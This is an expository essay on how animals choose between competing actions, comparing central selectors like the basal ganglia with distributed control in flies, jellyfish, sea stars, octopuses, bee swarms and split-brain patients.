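Rats can do a lot without basal ganglia. After experimenters remove all of the brain in front of the superior colliculus, a rat can still walk spontaneously, turn towards sounds, groom itself and tell foods apart. If someone places food among its whiskers, it turns, takes the food in its jaws and chews. Newborn rats, whose basal ganglia are still immature, also produce coordinated responses.

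Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2011), in *The medial reticular formation*, attribute these abilities to a column of large neurons that runs through the core of the brainstem. Their proposal extends the basal ganglia hypothesis, which Gurney and Prescott had helped to develop. The medial reticular formation has the connections a selector would need. It receives signals from the senses and internal organs, and in freely moving rats a single neuron there can respond to sight, sound, smell, touch and balance. It sends signals to every level of the spinal cord. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, about 90% of the nerve fibres that enter the spinal cord from the brain start in this region. In mammals, weak electrical stimulation of the region can move one limb or several.

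Humphries and colleagues built computer models of the structure to test whether it can choose between actions, since its connections alone don't show that it can. They arranged the neurons in clusters along the brainstem. Some neurons excite other clusters, and others inhibit their neighbours in the same cluster. When each cluster stood for a complete action, the model hardly selected between actions, because its outputs roughly followed its inputs. It did better when each cluster stood for part of an action. With three clusters, activity in the first could recruit the third and suppress the second. This arrangement also allows many different actions, since *N* clusters have 2ᴺ − 1 possible combinations, or 255 for eight clusters.

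However, the three-cluster model often chose wrongly when its inputs were closely matched, which is when an animal most needs arbitration. Humphries and colleagues suggest that more complex selectors, perhaps including the basal ganglia, evolved partly to handle such cases. They also tried to evolve the wiring of a six-cluster model that had to gather food and eat it elsewhere, but few versions worked, and those broke down easily.

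The basal ganglia might direct the reticular formation, or the two might run in parallel, with the basal ganglia vetoing some of the reticular formation's output, as a higher layer did in Brooks's robot. Surgery for Parkinson's disease supports the second arrangement, because destroying parts of the basal ganglia has restored voluntary movement in some patients. This would be odd if the basal ganglia were the only selector, but it makes sense if the disease was causing the basal ganglia to block other circuits that could select actions by themselves.

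### Competition between possible actions

Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, start from a different kind of choice. A mouse is running towards an obstacle that it could pass on either side. At first it can run straight ahead and still go either way. As it gets closer, the middle path becomes useless and the mouse has to turn. Its options keep changing as it runs, so it can't finish comparing them before it starts to act.

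On this view, the brain prepares several possible actions at once. Areas in the frontal and parietal cortex contain maps of movements, with a peak of activity for each action currently possible. These peaks inhibit one another. Other areas, including the basal ganglia, bias the competition with information about rules, rewards and drawbacks. Because the maps are linked in both directions, a lead in one spreads to the others. The brain selects whichever action first gains a strong enough lead in some areas to bring the rest into what Cisek calls a "distributed consensus", without a "single central executive" making the decision.

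The two researchers tested this idea in monkeys trained to move a cursor to one of two targets with different rewards. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare arm movements. When there was only one target, the size of its reward did not affect the neurons' activity. When there were two, the activity for each target rose with that target's reward and fell as the other target's reward increased. The other target's reward had a much stronger effect when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart.

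The effect of angle is the most informative result. Three drops of juice are better than two at any angle between the targets, so angle shouldn't affect a mechanism that compares only rewards. It should matter if movements compete, because an arm can aim between two nearby targets for a while but can't usefully aim between opposite ones. The result is good evidence that options compete on a map of movements. It doesn't show that the choice is made there, since a selector elsewhere could send the map signals that increasingly favor one option.

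It is also hard to show that two plans exist at once. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* reviews several studies that support simultaneous plans, but notes that Dekleva and colleagues interpret such recordings differently. If a monkey planned one reach on half the trials and the other reach on the rest, recordings averaged over all trials would still show two peaks. Experiments on people are similarly ambiguous. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets, but were better at stopping it. This fits the idea that competing plans weaken each other, but plans waiting for a central selector might also be weak.

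Cisek and Pastor-Bernier do include one influence that acts on every option. In another of their tasks, 15 tokens jump one by one into either of two targets, and a person or monkey has to guess which target will end up with more. The longer they wait, the weaker the evidence they accept. The proposed explanation is that a signal grows with time and intensifies the whole competition, so a smaller lead is enough to win. Like an inhibitory unit that sends every competitor the same signal, it helps the system reach a decision without determining which option wins.

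### Silencing the output

Recordings of competing plans can't show where the brain chooses between them, so researchers also disrupt the components that might make the choice. Disabling a component that selects between actions should change what the animal does when demands conflict, but leave each action intact when nothing competes with it. If the animal makes the same choices but moves more slowly, the component probably does something else.

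By this standard, some of the later evidence counts against the idea that the basal ganglia select actions. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier cite experiments in which inactivating the basal ganglia's main output structures made movements less vigorous but didn't impair selection. They suggest a compromise, in which the cortex selects *where* to reach and the basal ganglia influence *whether* to reach, run or do nothing. This is plausible, because one map can represent different targets for the same arm, whereas reaching and running have less in common. But the proposal came after the results it explains, and testing it requires experiments in which animals choose between different kinds of action.

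*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) challenges the idea of a simple gate more directly. In mice reaching for water, overall activity in the substantia nigra's output region rose during the reach, although a gate should open when its neurons fall silent. Silencing the region with light for four seconds made the mice reach less often and more slowly. A 12.5-millisecond pause in activity could abort a reach, while a burst of the same length made the reach faster and changed its path. A drug that suppressed the region more widely but less completely made movements slower and shorter without changing how often the mice succeeded.

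A defender of the gate can partly answer this evidence. Total activity could rise while the few neurons that block reaching fall silent, because in the model the neurons that block other actions can fire faster. Silencing the whole region might then release several commands at once, which would interfere with the reach. This doesn't explain why stimulating the region made reaching faster, but that result is in dispute because another group has reported that stimulation impairs reaching. The mice also had no competing task, so the experiment is better evidence about how the basal ganglia control a movement than about how an animal chooses one.

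Diseases are even less precise than drugs or light. In *Clinical severity in Parkinson’s disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation*, patients who had to choose between responses were slower, less accurate and more likely to miss a response. Their putamen, part of the striatum, was less active than usual, but so were their motor cortex and cerebellum. Any of these could have contributed to the errors.

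A lesion that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another area may have taken over the damaged area's function. At best, disabling an area shows whether the brain can manage without it, which may differ from whether the brain normally uses it.

### Recording across the mouse brain

Most recording studies cover a few areas that researchers already suspect are important. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, instead surveyed one side of most major brain divisions while mice in 12 laboratories did the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports 621,733 recorded signals, some of which combine several neurons, from 279 areas in 139 mice. About 75,700 passed strict tests for being single neurons.

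A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the centre. The pattern ranged from obvious to invisible. It was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other for a while, and then the odds reversed without warning. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials. When the pattern was invisible, they still chose the rewarded side 59% of the time by relying on which side had recently been more common.

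The researchers then tried to predict each choice from the activity of one brain area at a time during the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. This worked for many areas, including parts of the motor, frontal and visual cortex. Some of the strongest signals came from reticular areas in the hindbrain, from the thalamus and from the substantia nigra's output region. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

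The signal in the substantia nigra fits the basal ganglia hypothesis, the signal in the hindbrain fits a brainstem selector, and the wide spread of signals fits a distributed consensus. But activity in an area can predict a choice that was made elsewhere. Activity in the motor neurons of the paws' final common path would predict the turn extremely well, and nobody thinks those neurons decide which way to turn. Strong signals in the hindbrain may likewise come from carrying out the choice. The prediction method also doesn't separate the choice from factors that usually accompany it, such as the side on which the pattern appeared.

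Timing gives some evidence about which area decides, because that area must represent the choice before the areas that carry it out. Information about the pattern reached the primary visual cortex in about 42 milliseconds, but took about 100 to 120 milliseconds to appear in several midbrain and hindbrain areas. Meshulam and colleagues tested whether past activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another, and found that it mostly did so in both directions. A distributed consensus should produce this result, but so could a third area that drove both.

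Such comparisons work best when researchers record many areas in the same animal at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once while mice made complex sequences of licks. They could decode details of the movements from activity in more than 20 brain regions and trace where and when decision signals emerged. But the area where a preference first appears doesn't necessarily determine the choice, because other areas may override it.

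The wheel task tests only conflict between two actions that both use the front paws. Under Cisek's compromise, the cortex would therefore choose the direction, and the basal ganglia would affect whether the mouse turned the wheel at all. A task that made the mouse choose between turning the wheel and running from a threat would better test the role of the basal ganglia.

### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

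Recordings show which neurons are active, but not all the routes by which they could affect one another. A connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses that join them, shows those routes. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates et al., 2026) maps the brain of one adult female fruit fly together with its nerve cord, which does much the same work as a spinal cord. Earlier maps covered the two separately. This one contains 155,916 neurons. A team of 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting the computer-generated reconstruction.

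To estimate how strongly one neuron could affect another, Bates and colleagues imagined sending a steady signal into the first and calculated how much would reach the second by all routes. In simplified form, the activity of neuron *i* is

aᵢ = sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ

where *sᵢ* is any signal sent directly into the neuron, and *wᵢⱼ* is the fraction of its incoming synapses that come from neuron *j*. Suppose a touch neuron supplies 20% of the synapses on a middle neuron, which supplies 10% of those on a motor neuron. A signal of 1 in the touch neuron then produces 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in the motor neuron. If the touch neuron also supplies 5% of the motor neuron's synapses directly, the total is 0.07. The published score is the logarithm of this total plus a constant. It falls as the number of steps between two neurons grows, and it is simple enough to compute for about 24 billion pairs.

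Bates and colleagues applied the score to the fly's effector neurons, which control its muscles, glands and internal organs. For most groups of these neurons, the strongest influence came from sense organs in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the throat had the strongest influence on the neurons that move it. Moving the throat stimulates those sensors, so the sensors and neurons form a local feedback loop. More distant sensors had weaker effects. Signals from the crop, where the fly stores food, also reach the throat neurons and might stop the fly from swallowing when the crop is full.

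Longer connections join these local loops. About 1,300 neurons descend from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,850 ascend. Many of these neurons affect several body parts. When Bates and colleagues grouped them by their connections, most of the groups matched behaviours such as walking, grooming, feeding, reproduction and responding to threats. The threat group receives signals from neurons that detect approaching objects. It sends signals to the legs and wings, and to cells that release hormones, which could supply energy for an escape.

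The groups also affect one another, in a pattern that Bates and colleagues compare to Brooks's layered robots. One circuit seems to choose between standing still and walking. A neuron in the threat group can stiffen the fly's stance by tensing opposing muscles in all the legs. The same neuron also excites a neuron in the walking group that inhibits a cell known to start walking. A threat could therefore make the fly freeze without any component comparing the two actions.

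The central complex, which handles navigation, and the mushroom body, which learns associations with smells, had little influence on the fly's effector neurons, although researchers had proposed both regions as decision centres. They strongly influenced only a few types of ascending and descending neurons. Bates and colleagues conclude that such regions supervise certain actions but are "not essential for action". For example, one mushroom body neuron seems able to learn which smells are safe and to inhibit a cell that makes the fly back away. In experiments, damage to these regions had limited and specific effects, which supports Bates and colleagues' conclusion.

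### What the fly's wiring leaves open

The influence score ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits. If the middle neuron in the example inhibited the motor neuron, the true effect would be 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, but the score would still use 0.07. A neuron that starts an action can therefore have the same score as one that prevents it, which is a serious limitation for studying arbitration. Bates and colleagues partly make up for this by predicting each neuron's transmitter from its appearance, which lets them tell excitation from inhibition in particular circuits, such as the one for freezing.

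The map is also incomplete. Only 18% of its synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, mainly because many receiving branches are still fragments that haven't been attached to a neuron. The proportions of synapses between known cell types agree well with those in earlier maps, so the broad pattern is probably sound, but a missing connection could still change how a small circuit is interpreted. The behaviour labels are provisional too, since researchers already knew the functions of only about 9% of the ascending and descending neurons.

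A low influence score doesn't rule out a central selector. In the basal ganglia hypothesis, commands run directly to the movement systems and the selector only lifts the block on one of them, so the selector needs no short, strong route to the muscles. In a rat, the spinal reflex loops would probably score higher than the basal ganglia, even if the basal ganglia selected every important action. The claim that the fly's learning and navigation regions aren't essential is therefore better supported by the damage experiments than by the scores.

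Synapse counts also omit influences that don't travel through synapses. A hormone stops the egg-laying sea slug from eating its own eggs, and a map of its synapses wouldn't show that effect. Bates and colleagues write that their scores "are no substitute for experiments", but the map can help researchers choose which experiments to do. If the freezing circuit works as it appears to, silencing the neuron that inhibits walking should leave a threatened fly with stiff legs and an active command to walk. The commands to stiffen and to walk would then conflict at the leg muscles, which would show that a single connection normally prevents this conflict.

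## Animals with little or no central control

A fruit fly can manage without some of its brain regions, and jellyfish and sea stars have no brain. Prescott surveys animals for structures whose main function is to settle conflicts, to ask whether central selection was a forced move in evolution. The survey begins with jellyfish and their relatives and moves on to flatworms and vertebrates.

### Two nerve nets in a jellyfish

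The moon jellyfish, *Aurelia aurita*, has two largely separate nerve nets that can operate independently. One makes the animal swim by contracting the bell in regular pulses. The other spreads across the body and tentacles and coordinates local feeding movements. The nets meet in eight small clusters of neurons around the rim of the bell, each of which can produce a regular beat even when isolated from the rest of the swimming net. Activity in the feeding net can inhibit the swimming rhythm or, in some cases, speed it up.

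A moon jellyfish can stop swimming to feed because one of its nerve nets inhibits the other, so it doesn't need a third component to compare the two demands. Prescott likens this arrangement to the layers of Brooks's robot, in which one layer could suppress another's messages.

Separate behaviours can use the same nerves. The sea anemone *Actinia* produces feeding and escape from a single nerve net, using impulses of different frequencies. In the small jellyfish *Aglantha*, the same giant nerve fibres carry one kind of impulse for slow swimming and another for rapid escape. Escape can override slow swimming, but the slow-swimming circuits can also activate part of the escape system to pull in the tentacles. Prescott finds no specialised component for selecting between behaviours in this animal, although biologists have identified 12 distinct nerve circuits in it. During escape, an impulse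 travels round the bell in a few milliseconds, so the whole rim contracts almost at once.

### Flatworms without their brains

Flatworms are among the simplest animals with a left and right side, and they have brains. Prescott describes experiments in which Gruber and Ewer removed the brain of a marine flatworm, *Planocera*. The worm still made parts of its normal swimming and crawling movements but never combined them into the usual sequences. When turned upside down, it righted itself only after a lot of writhing.

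Koopowitz and colleagues studied feeding in a related worm, *Notoplana*. When food touches the rear edge of an intact worm, the worm grips it there, swings the front of its body round, takes hold with the front edge and passes the food to its mouth. A worm without a brain never turns this way. It moves the food along its underside directly to its mouth, and keeps doing so after its gut is full. When the experimenters left the brain in place but cut the main rear nerves on one side, the worm fed normally on the intact side and like a brainless worm on the other.

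The edges of the body therefore have their own feeding reflexes, which the brain normally suppresses in favour of a whole-body movement. Koopowitz and Keenan proposed that brains evolved because animals became two-sided and each side had to be informed of what the other was doing, to stop them "from engaging in contradictory activities". They reject the alternative explanation that brains formed at the front because the sense organs had gathered there. All the flatworms in this group have brains, but not all have sense organs concentrated at the front. Prescott interprets their proposal to mean that the first brains were central substrates for action selection, and suggests that these brains may have been a forced move.

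Fossil trails may be further evidence. Early tracks on the sea floor often cross themselves, but by about 540 million years ago some animals were leaving neat spirals and loops that don't. Prescott and Carl Ibbotson built a robot that made similar loops by laying a paper trail and following it. The robot had a sensor arm on each side. Either arm could steer it, but when both were active they sent conflicting signals and the robot went off course. So they added a mechanism that gave control to one side at a time and swapped sides every 30 seconds. Prescott speculates that the neat trails may mark when central selection evolved. But the robot's mechanism only followed a timer, so a neat trail isn't evidence that anything in the animal compared competing demands.

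The flatworm experiments show that these worms need their brains to coordinate their two sides, but not that the brain contains a central selector. Koopowitz's group found many neurons with cell bodies in one half of the brain and fibres that cross to the other side of the body, where they could suppress or assist responses. If the two sides suppress each other through these fibres, arbitration is distributed between them, even though it takes place in the head. Removing the brain from an animal that evolved with one is also a poor guide to what a two-sided animal could do if it had evolved without one.

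### How a sea star goes one way

A sea star has five arms, hundreds of tube feet and no brain. A ring of nerve tissue surrounds its mouth, and a nerve cord runs from the ring along each arm. Each tube foot can extend, stick to the ground, pull and let go. The animal would stay in place if half the feet stepped east and the other half stepped west.

Sea stars seem to coordinate the direction of their steps much more closely than the timing. In *Sea star inspired crawling and bouncing*, Heydari, Johnson and colleagues (2019) cite Kerkut's finding that the feet all step in the same direction but in no fixed order. In their model, every foot receives the same command, the direction of travel. Each foot pushes or pulls according to its own state, with no messages from the other feet. The feet affect one another only because they are attached to the same body. This was enough for the simulated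 sea star to crawl over varied ground. In some conditions the feet also fell into step and produced a bouncing gait like the one real sea stars use to move faster.

In *Tube feet dynamics drive adaptation in sea star locomotion*, Deridoux, Heydari and colleagues (2026) filmed sea stars from below through lit glass, on which each attached foot showed up as a bright spot. Fewer than 10% of the feet were attached at any time. Animals with more feet attached weren't faster, but those whose feet held on for longer were slower. The researchers then fitted some animals with 3D-printed backpacks. With an empty backpack, a foot stayed attached for an average of 4.3 seconds. When the backpack was loaded, the animals slowed down and the average rose, to 5.9 seconds with a load of a quarter of the animal's body mass and 8.4 seconds with a load of half.

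A model in which each foot responds only to its own length and angle produced the same trends. But for the heavier loads, Deridoux and colleagues increased the length at which a foot lets go, so the adjustment they meant to explain was partly built into the model. Their simulation of sea stars crawling upside down is better evidence because it reproduced the slower speed and longer attachment of real animals without any change in the settings. *Cooperative transport in sea star locomotion* describes a robot with purely local control that used more of its feet under heavier loads, as some sea stars do.

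None of this explains how the animal settles on a direction. Deridoux and colleagues assume in their model that a foot steps in the direction the body is already moving, and they accept that efficient movement seems to need central coordination of the stepping direction. The nerve ring is the obvious place to look for that coordination.

Experimenters have cut this ring in brittle stars, relatives of sea stars that walk with their arms. Kano, Kanauchi and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Control Mechanism for Determination of Moving Direction in Brittle Stars*, describe the results:

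- After one cut, the animals tended to move away from the cut.
- After two cuts that separated two arms from the other three, the groups often tried to walk in opposite directions.
- After cuts between all five arms, the animals didn't walk at all. When the experimenters applied an irritant to one arm, only that arm responded.

The arms therefore need the ring, but the second result is evidence against a single selector at one place in it. Such a selector would have stayed connected to only one of the groups, yet the arms within each group coordinated with each other.

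Kano and colleagues model the ring as five water tanks, one for each arm, with tubes between neighbours. The animal moves towards the arms with the highest water. If *aᵢ* is the level in tank *i*, then

τ daᵢ/dt = āᵢ − aᵢ + D(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ₊₁ − 2aᵢ)

Here āᵢ is the level the tank would have on its own. An irritant lowers it and an attractive stimulus raises it. D measures how easily water flows between neighbours, and τ measures how slowly the levels change. If D is 1, and āᵢ is 0 for one irritated arm and 1 for the other four, the irritated arm's tank settles at about 0.55, its two neighbours at 0.82 and the two tanks opposite at 0.91. The animal moves away from the irritant, although each tank exchanges water only with its neighbours and nothing compares all five levels.

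The model shows only that a ring could settle on a direction this way. Kano and colleagues know of no physiological counterpart to the water levels. To reproduce the effect of a single cut, they assume that water leaks from the severed tube. Their simulated arms also keep pushing after they are completely isolated, whereas real arms go limp.

*Decentralized neural dynamics and sensory constraints shape brittle star locomotion* (Marzougui, Adriaens and Wyffels, 2026) describes a simulated brittle star that learned to walk with a separate network in each arm, linked through a nerve ring. The networks behaved as oscillators that synchronised through the ring. The simulated animal rowed as real brittle stars usually do, with one arm leading, its two neighbours rowing together and the others trailing. This gait is symmetrical between left and right, so it bears on Koopowitz and Keenan's proposal.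 The two sides do need information about each other, but a ring of connections can supply it without a brain.

### What an octopus's arms can do

An octopus has a large brain, but the nerve cords in its arms together contain four times as many neurons, according to *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024). Each arm is extremely flexible and has hundreds of suckers that can move independently.

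An octopus arm can produce complicated movements without the brain. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues reported that an arm whose connections to the brain had been cut still extended when they touched its skin or stimulated its nerve cord. The movement was almost identical to the reach of an intact octopus, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The brain may therefore only have to start a reach and set its direction, while the arm's own nerves control the details.

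Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that the suckers on severed octopus arms grip many surfaces but not octopus skin, apparently because of a chemical in the skin. This helps stop an octopus's eight arms from grabbing one another, without any part of the animal having to track where they all are. Intact octopuses sometimes did grab a severed arm, so the brain can probably override this avoidance.

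Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported in 2011 that octopuses could learn to put one arm through a tube into whichever of three compartments had a visual mark. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it couldn't simply follow the taste of food, but the octopus could see the target through the transparent walls. Central control must therefore have used information from the eyes to help guide a single arm. As in Heydari and colleagues' model of the sea star, a shared signal can set the destination while local circuits handle much of the movement.

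Recent anatomy shows how signals could travel between these levels. Olson and colleagues found that the arm's nerve cord has repeated segments, and that several neighbouring segments must work together to control the arm's muscles. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, traced bundles of fibres that run along the arm, some mainly serving the suckers and others the arm muscles. The large tract linking the arms to the brain also seems to carry fibres that begin and end within one arm. An arm therefore has the wiring to coordinate distant suckers by itself, but tracing fibres doesn't show which movements they coordinate.

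In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) used a simulated crawler inspired by the octopus to measure the benefits and drawbacks of central control. The crawler is a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction passes along the body automatically, so the suckers only have to learn when to stick. In one version, each sucker learns on its own, using the state of the springs beside it, but all the suckers get the same reward, the speed of the whole body. In another, a single controller receives the state of every spring and controls every sucker.

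The separate suckers learned to crawl, but they moved more slowly and jerkily than suckers under a single controller, which also coped better when suckers failed. However, the single controller has much more to learn. With 12 suckers there are 11 springs, each either stretched or compressed, and 12 choices of whether to stick. This gives 2¹¹ × 2¹², or about 8.4 million, combinations to evaluate, while the separate suckers need fewer than 100 values between them. A few control centres, each in charge of several neighbouring suckers, did nearly as well as the single controller and needed much less computation. Full centralisation therefore produced the fastest crawling but was not the most efficient arrangement, even in a body with only one task. The crawler had no competing goals, so these results provide little evidence about choosing between goals.

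### Whether an octopus has one consciousness

Carls-Diamante (2017), in *The octopus and the unity of consciousness*, argues that if octopuses are conscious, their consciousness may not be unified. The argument assumes that the structure of an animal's consciousness is related to that of its nervous system. The octopus nervous system has three anatomically distinct parts, which work largely independently and communicate little. The arms do much of the sensory processing and motor control that a vertebrate's brain would do. The octopus also relies much less than vertebrates on a point-by-point map of its body and on a sense of where its limbs are. Mather (2021), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, points to another possible division, between the left and right sides of the brain.

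*Distributed Nervous System, Disunified Consciousness?* (2020) objects that a divided nervous system can't simply be matched with a divided consciousness, because it is far from clear what "unity" means. It argues that researchers first have to explain how the animal combines what it senses with what it does, which is called sensorimotor integration. On this view, the structure of consciousness depends partly on the outside world and partly on how the body, senses and nervous system let the animal interact with it. An octopus that watches a crab and reaches for it might integrate sight and touch through the action itself, even if its brain and arms exchange few signals.

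The reply is right that anatomy alone doesn't settle whether consciousness is unified, as Hurley also argued. But the reply doesn't establish that octopus consciousness is unified, because the two piano movers also integrate what they sense with what they do, and they remain two subjects.

Another possibility is that the arms' independent processing isn't conscious at all. Human spinal reflexes also work without the brain, and few people conclude that the spinal cord is a second subject. The fact that a severed arm can extend is therefore weak evidence of a separate consciousness. In the maze experiment, the octopus used sight to guide an arm, which is some evidence of integration but doesn't show whether what the arm felt and what the eyes saw were part of the same experience.

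### A swarm choosing one home

When a honeybee colony reproduces, the queen leaves with thousands of bees to find a new nest. The swarm has only one queen, so it can't split between two sites. Scouts search the surroundings and report back. Most of the bees never visit a site, and most scouts visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The swarm can therefore choose the best site even though hardly any bee has compared the options.

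*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process:

1. A scout that has found a possible site returns and performs a waggle dance, which tells other scouts where it is. The better the site seems, the more intensely the scout dances.
2. Other scouts follow the dance, visit the site and may start to dance for it too.
3. A scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a scout that is dancing for another. A dancer that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again.
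4. The swarm has chosen when the number of scouts committed to one site reaches a quorum.

Scouts rate the sites on a common scale through their dances, but no bee collects the ratings and picks a winner. The swarm can deadlock if the scouts stay evenly split between two equally good sites.

The equations in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* can show how stop signals prevent this. For two equally good sites, let *x₁* and *x₂* be the fractions of scouts committed to each, and *u* the fraction still uncommitted. Then

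dx₁/dt = γu − αx₁ + ρux₁ − βx₁x₂

with a matching equation for the second site. The terms stand for scouts that find the site themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts that dances recruit, and scouts that stop signals make uncommitted. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to a small lead *d* = *x₁* − *x₂*:

dd/dt = (ρu − α)d

The lead grows if ρu is greater than α. Stop signals don't appear in this equation, because both sites lose scouts to them at the same rate. They affect the lead indirectly by keeping more scouts uncommitted, and the site with more dancers recruits more of those scouts.

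Suppose γ and α are 0.1 and ρ is 1 (these rates are invented). Without stop signals, about 46% of the scouts are committed to each site and 8% are uncommitted. Since 0.08 is less than 0.1, any small lead shrinks and the deadlock lasts. With β at 1, an even split leaves a third of the scouts at each site and a third uncommitted. A small lead then grows until about 89% of the scouts are committed to one site and 1% to the other.

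If both sites are poor and dances recruit few scouts, the same stop signals may not be enough to settle the choice. With ρ at 0.15 and the other rates unchanged, a small lead shrinks again, so the swarm stays undecided and its scouts can keep looking for something better. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that interactions between animals in groups appear very similar to those between neurons in brain circuits. One example is the mutual suppression between hunger and thirst in Marshall and colleagues' model.

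The swarm clearly makes a unified choice without a central selector. It also gives us a reason not to infer a single subject from unified choice, since few people would conclude that the swarm has an experience of its own beyond those of any conscious bees in it.

### Small repertoires and slow lives

These animals show that coordinated behaviour does not require a central selector. A defender of central control can reply that they manage without one because their lives are simple. A jellyfish has only three competing behaviours (swimming, feeding and escaping), too few for a central selector to save any wiring. Fixed priorities may also work well for it, because escaping from a predator nearly always matters more than feeding.

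Slowness may also help animals manage without central control. The sea stars that Deridoux and colleagues filmed crawled at about a millimetre per second, which leaves plenty of time for signals to pass round the nerve ring. A swarm can take hours or days to choose a home, but a mouse that sees a cat has to act much faster. Animals without a central selector aren't always slow, since *Aglantha* escapes within a fraction of a second. But its escape is a single, largely fixed response, which is easier than quickly weighing several options.

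The octopus comes closest to combining a large repertoire of behaviors, rapid movement and distributed control, but it also has a large brain. None of the brainless animals here has both a large repertoire and rapidly changing priorities. This is some evidence that central control is useful to animals with demanding lives. However, such animals also tend to have good eyes and learn a lot, and a brain may be useful for vision and learning even if it isn't needed to settle conflicts.

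If nervous systems became centralized several times independently, that would be stronger evidence that centralization was forced than if it happened once in a shared ancestor. Prescott reports two possible cases. Two groups of jellyfish have nerve nets condensed into rings, which may have evolved separately because efficient, directed swimming requires them. The brains of the simplest flatworms also vary so much that they may have evolved from nerve nets several times. Similar pressures seem to have brought nerves together in both cases. But nerves can gather in a ring or a head because this shortens the distance signals travel, so these cases are better evidence that animals need fast communication between their parts than that they need one part to control the others.

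## Split-brain patients and conjoined twins

Most of the fast communication between the left and right hemispheres of the human brain runs through the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 250 million nerve fibres. Since about 1940, surgeons have occasionally cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between them. People who have had this operation, known as split-brain patients, show what happens to control when two partly separated systems share one body.

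The separation is only partial because deeper structures, including the superior colliculus, stay connected. A callosotomy cuts only the corpus callosum, while a commissurotomy also cuts smaller bridges between the hemispheres. After recovering, patients usually report feeling the same as before, and their families agree. The neurologist Akelaitis examined the first group in the 1940s and found very little wrong. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, says this was likely because the surgeon probably hadn't cut all the fibres and the tests weren't designed to examine one hemisphere at a time.

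### Testing one hemisphere at a time

When a person looks straight at a dot, whatever is to the left of the dot reaches the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Fine movements of each hand depend mainly on the opposite hemisphere, and in most people speech depends on the left one. An experimenter can therefore send a picture to one hemisphere and ask for a response that depends on the same hemisphere or the other one.

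In a test that Roger Sperry described in 1968, a dollar sign flashes on a split-brain patient's left and a question mark on his right. The patient says that he saw a question mark. He then closes his eyes and draws what he saw, using his left hand. He draws a dollar sign but says that he drew a question mark. When he opens his eyes, he corrects himself, though he may not know why he drew the dollar sign.

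Sperry's patient also said that he had seen nothing on the left, which became the textbook description of the condition. But De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that every patient tested so far can tell that something has appeared on the left, and where, and can say so aloud. Most patients can't, however, compare its shape or identity with that of something on the right. Those who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it.

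### Conflict between the hands

Bill Jenkins, who had split-brain surgery in 1962, tried to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. He scored zero using both hands but did well using only his left. The right hemisphere is usually better at this kind of puzzle, so his right hand had probably been getting in the way. Only one hemisphere controlled each hand, but the two hands were working on the same blocks without a common plan.

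Some patients have similar trouble at home. Schechter mentions a left hand that unbuttons a shirt while the patient is trying to button it, and another that picks up supermarket items the patient doesn't intend to buy. The patient in Korsgaard's note, whose hands conflicted over hugging his wife, had the same kind of trouble. Such conflicts are most common in the weeks after surgery, though some patients still complain about the left hand later.

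The two hemispheres can exchange little information about what they receive, but they don't conflict constantly. They have the same past and usually the same surroundings, so they are unlikely to start different actions. They can also produce a joint response without exchanging much information. *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) describes a test in which patients saw one letter on each side and had to press "yes" if either was a vowel. They answered in about 0.8 seconds when both letters were vowels, but took about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds when both were consonants. Gazzaniga proposes that either hemisphere starts a "yes" as soon as it receives a vowel, and that "no" follows only when no "yes" has come. On this account, the patient can answer for both letters by distributed arbitration, without anything in the brain putting the letters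 together.

### Doing two things at once

Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga reported in 1985 that the operation can even improve performance. They showed a patient known as J.W. two grids of nine squares, one on each side of the dot. An X moved through four squares of each grid. A second sequence then appeared in one grid, and J.W. had to say whether it matched the first sequence there. People with an intact corpus callosum did well when the X had followed the same path in both grids, but no better than chance when the paths differed. J.W. did equally well in both conditions, apparently because he kept two different paths as two simple patterns, while the others combined them into one large pattern that was too complex to remember.

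The two hands' movements can separate too. In *Dissociation of Spatial and Temporal Coupling in the Bimanual Movements* (Franz, Eliassen and colleagues, 1996), J.W. and three other men drew a line with each hand, without seeing their hands. When one line was horizontal and the other vertical, the other men's lines became distorted, and one of them could hardly draw straight at all. J.W. drew more accurately when the directions differed. In a second task, with three-sided figures, the other men took about 160 milliseconds longer to start when the two figures had different orientations, while J.W. started just as quickly either way.

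His hands still moved in sync, however. In the line task, they reversed direction within ten milliseconds of each other on more than 95% of strokes, much like everyone else's. Franz and colleagues conclude that the corpus callosum carries the interference between two spatial plans, but that something else keeps the hands in time. This could be a single processor that releases both commands, or each hemisphere's response to feeling both arms move.

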